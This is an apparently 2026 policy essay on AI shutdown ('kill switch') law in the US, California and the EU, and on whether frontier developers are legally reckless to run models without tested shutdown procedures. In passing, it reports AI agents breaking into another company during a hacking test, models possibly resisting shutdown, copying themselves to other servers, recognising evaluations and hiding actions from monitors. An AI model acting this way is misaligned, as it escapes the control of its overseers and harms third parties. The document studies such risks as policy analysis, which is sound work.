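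The count is low partly because of what Perez included. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company commitments, few of which could bind anyone. Without those 22, the count is seven out of eighteen.

His finding about the United States does not depend on the total. The closest thing to a shutdown requirement in American AI law is a labelling rule in California's AI Transparency Act. If a customer alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

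### What existing law asks for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither law lets an official interrupt a model. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

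A reporting deadline would have changed little in July. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after learning of it, and by then the intrusion was over.

SB 53 could still have some effect on shutdown, because it requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company committed to a monthly shutdown drill in its framework, it would be legally required to run the drill. But Perez found nothing in the leading frameworks about halting a model that is already running, so the state has no such commitment to enforce.

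The EU goes further. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require providers of AI used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and it does not give any public authority power over the button.

The duty also applies to the finished system, which may contain another company's model. If a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider. The company that trained the model, and may still run it, then only has to cooperate with the new provider and give it information and reasonable technical access. Perez points out that the duty can fall on the party less able to stop the system.

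For general-purpose models, Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision for stopping such models. Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, so it is poorly suited to a prototype that only the developer's staff use.

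The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It lists losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" among the risks that signatories have to assess. Signatories promise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they find the risks unacceptable. Each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable, as it does under its own safety framework.

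### What a developer would have to be able to stop

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. They would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill extended the requirement to operators of computing clusters, whom most shutdown rules do not cover. It did not give any official the power to order a shutdown.

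The AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability, but only for some companies. According to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, it applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It covers a company only if the company offers the technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that spent billions building a superintelligence but sold nothing would fall outside the bill, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security widened the definitions by rule.

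The bill's list of incidents has a larger gap. It leaves out anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a hacking evaluation, and the breaches Anthropic and Meta disclosed also began in tests. A lawyer could argue that agents are no longer in a test once they have broken into another company. The bill does say that red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

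The exclusion sensibly protects a developer from an emergency order when a model misbehaves in a test designed to make it misbehave. The drafters could keep that protection by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment. California's reporting law may have a similar gap. Newsom's September order called for a definition of critical incidents that would include the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

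The experts he convened reported in November. Their proposals appear in the last row of this table.

| Measure | What it requires on stopping | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ability to shut down training, the model and the derivatives a developer controls | No official | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing; developers report incidents | No official | In force |
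| New York RAISE Act | Nothing; developers report incidents | No official | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A stop procedure in high-risk systems | The human overseer | Enacted, but not yet in effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model on request | European Commission | Enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop a model's output, end or suspend access, and shut the system down | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not enacted; with a House subcommittee when Perez wrote in October |
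| California's November proposals | Verified plans for shutting models down | State officials | Recommendations; lawmakers have drafted bills |

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The simplest answer to Klaassen and Frazier's question about who should trigger a switch is the developer, which knows its systems best.

The campaign group ControlAI thinks this is not enough. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer notices a serious problem in another company's system and needs hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A regulator might also need to stop several companies at once.

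Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "very unlikely" to be able to use a shutdown law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He thinks the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways".

The wording of the House bill gives him some support. The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, but the incident need not have hurt anyone. A model only has to have concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might qualify. The response must be proportionate, but the Secretary also decides, at least initially, what is proportionate.

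A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules would give companies some protection, but a company with a good case might still lose a week's business before the Secretary answered.

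The bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the full fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. But the Attorney General could also take the company to court.

California's November proposals set a different trigger. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could issue an order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Saxena's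 *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* adds that officials could use this power only if the developer could not or would not contain the system.

This version would be harder to misuse over a minor malfunction, and it would let officials act before any harm occurred. Its weakness is that the company holds most of the evidence. To address this, the panel proposes that licensed auditors examine models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. Perez likewise wants supervisors and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop would depend on.

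Giving the power to too many officials can also make it less useful. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that this arrangement would work in a real emergency, because it is unclear which agency should act.

The federal government has already forced two models offline without a shutdown law, and opponents of such a law have to account for that. *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode, which is that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. Anthropic, the company affected, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical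 facts".

Anyone who fears that officials will misuse a shutdown power therefore has a reason to want a statute, which could limit when officials use the power and give the company a right of appeal. That reason is weaker if officials can ignore the statute and use their older powers instead, and the House bill would not stop them from using export controls again.

### Having a switch and showing that it works

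The House bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop their systems, but not to practise using it. The Secretary would have to verify that a company had carried out an emergency order, but the bill requires no routine test before such an order. A developer could therefore comply for years without anyone testing its shutdown capability. The public might not find out, because the bill exempts the non-public information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

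The Secretary could add a testing requirement when writing the detailed rules, but it would be safer to put one in the statute. Thierer warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to exceed it. His warning applies most strongly to a rule that a company can satisfy with paperwork alone. If the rule requires a successful drill in front of an outside observer, even a company that does only the minimum has shown that it can stop its model under the conditions of the drill.

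California has moved towards requiring a shutdown capability. In his September order, Newsom asked for a switch and for an independent organisation to verify continually that it works. Under the November report, large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

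According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, covering training runs, agents and user access. Independent technical bodies would test the plans periodically, partly to check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

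Of the measures in the table, this one comes closest to what critics such as Lieu and Newport want. It would depend heavily on the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and that it be able to revoke the licences of auditors who are not independent enough.

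Perez's incident data also give some reason to put a duty to build and test a shutdown capability ahead of the power to order a shutdown. He found 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems in which a stop was possible but absent. Thirty lacked the technology to stop the system, and only five lacked the legal authority. An official with full power to order a stop could have done little in those 30 cases. But only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the data are weak evidence about frontier models.

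### Who wants a law, and how likely one is

A legal requirement also has support within the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks a shutdown switch may need to be mandatory. A company could have good reason to want such a law even if its own switch works well. Spending money on drills would no longer put it at a disadvantage, and a rival's accident would be less likely to damage the whole industry.

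President Trump generally opposes new AI rules. In September he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). His June executive order on AI states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the accord he signed with six companies in September does not mention halting a system. Hale reported that the British government has also rejected calls for a kill switch.

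Trump's position can be coherent even though his own Commerce Department forced the largest withdrawal of the year. An administration may want to keep its freedom to act case by case and refuse to write rules that would bind it. That approach hurts the companies, because they cannot know in advance what will get a model withdrawn.

Another AI bill before Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House, would set national standards for risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, according to an op-ed published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. As the op-ed describes it, the bill would do more to reveal a danger than to stop one. The AI Kill Switch Act had only one cosponsor when Perez wrote in October, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

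California looks more likely to pass a law, but probably not this year. Newsom wanted one within 30 days, before he leaves office. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that all pending bills died when the old legislature's term ended on 30 November. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra takes over as governor.

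Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue an order the following week to let state agencies start preparing. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The order can save time later, but only the legislature can create the shutdown power.

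### What a legal duty would settle

A statute would give both sides of the dispute a definite standard for judging companies. Suppose the law required every frontier developer, once a year, to stop its largest model within an hour in front of an auditor. A company that skipped the drill would fall below that standard, and its critics would not have to argue about what a careful company would do.

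California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to hold the company legally responsible. No Californian statute required OpenAI to have a tested means of stopping its agents. That does not show that OpenAI was careful enough, and it is still open to argument whether going without such a measure falls below what the public may expect of a developer.

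Both sides can cite the failed bills. Since 2024 every large developer has had reason to know that legislators considered a shutdown capability important enough to require, so none can easily claim never to have thought of one. A developer can reply that a governor vetoed the requirement and that Congress has not enacted one, but this defence is weak. A governor may veto a whole bill for reasons unrelated to a particular clause, and a bill introduced in July may have run out of time.

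## When going ahead without a safeguard is reckless

American criminal law has a definition of recklessness that does not depend on any AI statute. It comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on. Under section 2.02(2)(c), people act recklessly if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that their conduct will cause harm. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given what the accused knew and was trying to do.

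Under the same section, people act knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause the harm, and negligently if they should have noticed the risk but did not. A driver who sees the brake warning light and sets off down a mountain road anyway is reckless, while one who never looks at the dashboard is negligent.

Lawyers also use the term gross negligence, mostly in civil cases, for care that falls far below the ordinary standard. The Code does not define it separately, but it requires a gross deviation before treating negligence as a crime, so its negligence is closer to gross negligence than to an everyday lapse. Recklessness differs from both because it requires awareness of the risk. Not all states keep the terms separate. Illinois has enacted nearly the Code's wording, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes* (2026), but a South Carolina homicide law requires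 "criminal negligence" and defines it as reckless disregard for others' safety, according to *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007).

The Code's definition is a useful standard for thinking about what developers do. Applying it does not establish guilt, because a court would need a particular offence, a particular harm and proof that the company caused it. The standard can still apply to companies, since a corporation can count as a "person" under the Code. And although the Code rarely punishes a mere failure to act, developers are accused of actively training and running powerful models without a tested way to stop them.

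The criminal law test for recklessness is partly subjective and partly objective, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The defendant must have known of the risk, but whether taking it was justified depends on what a reasonable person would have done. Under this test, a developer's sincere belief that a risk is worth taking is not enough to justify it.

### What the developers know

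On 26 October, Anthropic published its IPO prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also told investors that a model could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

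Other warnings concern the tests meant to reveal danger in time. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic admitted that models may recognise an evaluation, which limits what the company can learn from it. Some abilities may also go unnoticed until they have caused a serious incident after release. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) quotes the filing as saying that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", because Anthropic's models now help to build their successors.

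A prospectus is unusual evidence because investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's use of "could" also doesn't specify a probability. By contrast, the blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. The filing still shows that Anthropic has considered that a model might resist shutdown, so neither point matters much to whether the company is aware of the risk.

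Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "building it too fast is reckless". He worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

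People outside Anthropic also know of the danger. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there is a real risk of AI development accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They disagree about the remedy. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately slowing the frontier would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. The statement is about systems that automated research might soon produce, so it is weak evidence that the signatories think today's models are out of control.

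These warnings are all general, but recklessness under the Code requires that someone knew of the risk in a particular course of conduct. That can be much harder to show inside a large company. For instance, when OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, the leaders handling the outage apparently did not know of the danger signs that colleagues had seen in May. They should have known, so the restart looks more like negligence than recklessness.

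### Whether working on a risk is disregarding it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answers the charge of recklessness by arguing that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that good choices can make it very small. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In ordinary English, it would be strange to say that a company disregards a danger it studies, publishes reports about and spends money on.

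But work on a danger counts only to the extent that it reduces that danger. A haulier who knows that a lorry's brakes are failing and spends heavily on better headlights is still disregarding the brakes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects more broadly that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, although Anthropic's whole strategy depends on that claim.

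The share of computing power a company devotes to safety research doesn't settle whether it is reckless to go ahead without a tested shutdown procedure. Wang and Soni report that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for research in a sample week in July went to safety. A shutdown drill uses hardly any computing power, so a company could devote ten times as much to safety research and still leave the engineer on duty unsure whether she is allowed to stop a model.

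Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run is good evidence that it does not disregard the risks of AI in general. A narrower risk is that staff will need to stop a model quickly and be unable to. Developers have published little evidence that they have rehearsed a quick shutdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are attending to this risk.

### The price of a tested shutdown mechanism

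Even a substantial risk can be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's drafters, who say that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for a good reason is not reckless. The reason for taking a risk has to be weighed against the danger, and the best-known way of doing this comes from a case about a barge.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York harbour should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that the owner should take a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. This is a test for negligence, so a company that fails it is not necessarily reckless. But a company will find it difficult to justify taking a known risk that it could have reduced with little effort or expense.

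No precaution works perfectly, so what matters is how much it reduces the probability of harm. A precaution pays for itself when that reduction equals B ÷ L, its cost divided by the loss it is meant to prevent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tested shutdown mechanism costs one developer $200 million a year, including staff, drills, interrupted service and false alarms.

| Loss from one disaster | Reduction in yearly probability at which the mechanism breaks even |
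|---|---|
| $100 million, the House bill's economic threshold | None is enough, because the mechanism costs twice the loss |
| $10 billion | 2 percentage points |
| $200 billion, the low end of Amodei's botnet figure | 0.1 percentage points |
| Every human life, valued at $10 million each | About 1 in 400 million |

The mechanism is not worth its cost if the worst it can prevent is one $100 million accident a year. It is much easier to justify if it could prevent a botnet from causing $200 billion in damage. If such a disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the mechanism would only need a one in ten chance of preventing it to repay its cost. If the chance were 0.05 percent, even a perfect mechanism would cost more than it saved.

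The richest developers can afford the safeguard. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to thezvi, so the hypothetical cost would be less than 0.2% of its cash.

A company may still value a safeguard less than the public does, because the company cannot lose more than it is worth. A developer worth $20 billion that caused $200 billion of damage would go bankrupt, and others would bear most of the loss. For that developer, the mechanism breaks even only if it cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, ten times the reduction needed for society as a whole. Insurers could narrow the gap by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

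#### Where the arithmetic breaks down

In the last row of the table, where the loss is extinction, a precaution passes the test if it reduces the risk by one in 400 million. Nobody can tell that reduction from none, so almost any precaution would pass, including useless ones. The same arithmetic could favour racing ahead if faster AI had a one-in-400-million chance of preventing extinction from some other cause. Hand's method suits recurring losses that survivors can make good. A harbour company can budget for an average year of barge accidents, but an average doesn't help people prepare for a single loss that nobody survives.

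Disagreement about probabilities makes it hard to judge whether the mechanism is worth its cost, even for smaller disasters. A pessimist might put the yearly chance of the $200 billion botnet at 5 percent and a sceptic at 0.01 percent. If the mechanism stopped a fifth of such disasters, the pessimist would value it at $2 billion a year, ten times its cost, and the sceptic at $4 million, a fiftieth of its cost. Averaging the two values does not help much, because the result, just over $1 billion, is almost exactly half the pessimist's figure and barely depends on the sceptic's.

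Critics who expect a superintelligence to defeat any switch would put the reduction in probability close to zero. That estimate gives them a reason not to train such a system at all, and little reason to spend $200 million a year on drills.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, so they look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger turns out to be small. A rehearsed shutdown seems to be such a measure, because the same procedure helps a company deal with a stolen password or a faulty update, which even the sceptic expects to happen. If those everyday benefits covered most of the cost, the sceptic and the pessimist could both support it without agreeing about the risk of catastrophe.

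### What a delay would cost

Halting development until a shutdown mechanism is ready, unlike paying for the mechanism, hurts people outside the company because it postpones whatever good the technology would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths (again, an invented assumption), each year of delay would lead to 12 million more deaths, or 0.15 percent of the roughly eight billion people alive. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points.

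If the risk is 10 to 25 percent, as Amodei estimates, a delay would need to remove only a small part of it to be worthwhile. Removing one percentage point would save, on average, more than six times as many lives as the lost cures would have. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would reject the delay, because even eliminating that risk would save fewer lives than the cures.

Whether a delay reduces the risk also depends on how people use the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If one company waited while its competitors carried on, AI's cures and its dangers would both arrive nearly as soon.

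A shutdown drill should take far less than a year to prepare, and much of the preparation can be done while a model is still in training. If the drill delayed a launch by one week, the break-even reduction would fall to about 0.003 percentage points. The benefits of AI are therefore a serious argument against a long halt, but only a weak one against testing shutdown before going ahead.

### If one company stops

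Developers' most common reply is that stopping alone would achieve nothing. In a comment on the employees' statement, quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote, "No individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while leaving the world no safer.

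The same reasoning applies to countries. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

A stronger version of the reply is that stopping would make things worse, because a less careful company would take the lead. This holds only if the company that stays is more careful than those that would replace it, and if its care reduces risk by more than its presence adds by speeding up the race. Suppose its withdrawal would add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by letting a worse company lead, but remove three by slowing the race. The company should then withdraw, though it should stay if the two figures were swapped.

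Nobody has measured either number. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice, partly through recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the policy. thezvi replies that Anthropic's lead also pushes its rivals to race harder, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying in a footnote that a company that is not in front has the same effect, only weaker.

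There is also reason to distrust the argument when a company makes it about itself. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, but they cannot all be right, and they profit from believing it. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI becomes able to improve itself, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies staying in the race but not doing so without a tested shutdown mechanism. Rehearsing a shutdown does not give any rival the lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a laboratory could publish who has the power to stop its systems without slowing its research or revealing what its models can do. A company that stays at the frontier because it is more careful than its rivals has even more reason to show that it can stop its own models.

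### People who never agreed to the risk

In the drafters' example, the surgeon's patient normally agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it. Investors in Anthropic are in a similar position, since they can read 93 pages of risks and decide not to buy the shares. Most people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have no such choice, and some of them will never use the technology. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic's warnings raise "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

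Taken strictly, the objection would also rule out driving and flying, which endanger pedestrians and people under flight paths without their agreement. If a risky activity needed everyone's agreement, any one person could block nearly anything. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure.

Societies usually manage dangerous activities by having elected governments set conditions for them and by making those who cause harm pay for it. Few laws yet deal with stopping a dangerous frontier AI model, and compensation would run out in the disasters people fear most. Amodei himself writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

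A risk imposed without consent can be justified, but it has to meet a higher standard. In Hand's terms, we could count harm to people who never agreed to the risk at double its value. The break-even reduction for the $200 billion botnet would then fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percentage points. Nobody can prove that two is the right multiplier, but it is hard to see why the multiplier should be less than one, which is in effect what a company assumes when it counts only the losses it would have to pay.

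### Reactors, airliners and railway brakes

The last element of the test, gross deviation, requires comparing the conduct with how responsible people behave. Other dangerous industries can serve as a comparison, although they adopted their safeguards at very different stages.

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, set up three ways to stop it before they started it. They had an automatic safety rod, another rod on a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and a crew with buckets of neutron-absorbing liquid to end the reaction. On the morning of the first run, the automatic rod dropped unexpectedly because the team had set its trigger too low, and Enrico Fermi paused the work for lunch. No safety law required these precautions, but American regulations now require power reactors to have two independent systems for controlling the reaction.

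The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but the United States did not start certifying aircraft until after Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. Today a manufacturer has to show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. In one required test, pilots accelerate a fully loaded aircraft, abandon the take-off at high speed and stop with brakes that are nearly worn out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants a similar system for frontier AI, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release that falls short.

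Railways waited longest, with British passenger trains running for about sixty years before Parliament required continuous automatic brakes, which engage on every carriage if the train separates. Government inspectors had recommended them for years, but many companies had resisted the expense. In June 1889, the crew of an overloaded excursion train divided it on a hill near Armagh. The rear carriages ran back down into the next train, killing about 80 people, and Parliament made the brakes compulsory within three months.

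AI developers look fairly normal compared with the early railways. But under the Code, recklessness depends on the circumstances a person knew about, and frontier developers have described the possible catastrophe in more detail than any Victorian railway director did. In that respect they are closer to the Chicago physicists. However, the physicists could calculate how their reactor would behave, while AI developers cannot do this for a new model, which makes a shutdown switch harder to design but also more necessary.

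A developer could answer that it should be compared with its competitors, none of which has published a full shutdown test either. Hand rejected a similar defence in 1932. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but he held the owners responsible anyway because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an available safeguard. His ruling concerned ordinary care, however, and it is harder to call a company's conduct a gross deviation when every other company does the same.

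An industry can be reckless, in that it runs an unjustifiable risk, even if each company in it acts sensibly given what the others do. The employees' statement describes almost exactly this situation, with every company under "intense competitive pressure" and no means of slowing down together. The remedy is an agreement or a law, and governments share the blame for the lack of one. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

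A company is itself reckless if it omits precautions it could take without anyone's permission, such as rehearsing a shutdown, letting the engineer on duty stop a run, or keeping an evaluation closed after a problem until someone has explained it. Before July 2026, a developer could perhaps say that the risk of an agent breaking into a stranger's computers was only theoretical. A developer that has since read OpenAI's chronology and still runs similar hacking tests with no rule for when to stop them would be ignoring a danger it knows is real, even though such a rule is easy to set. That would come very close to the Code's definition of recklessness.
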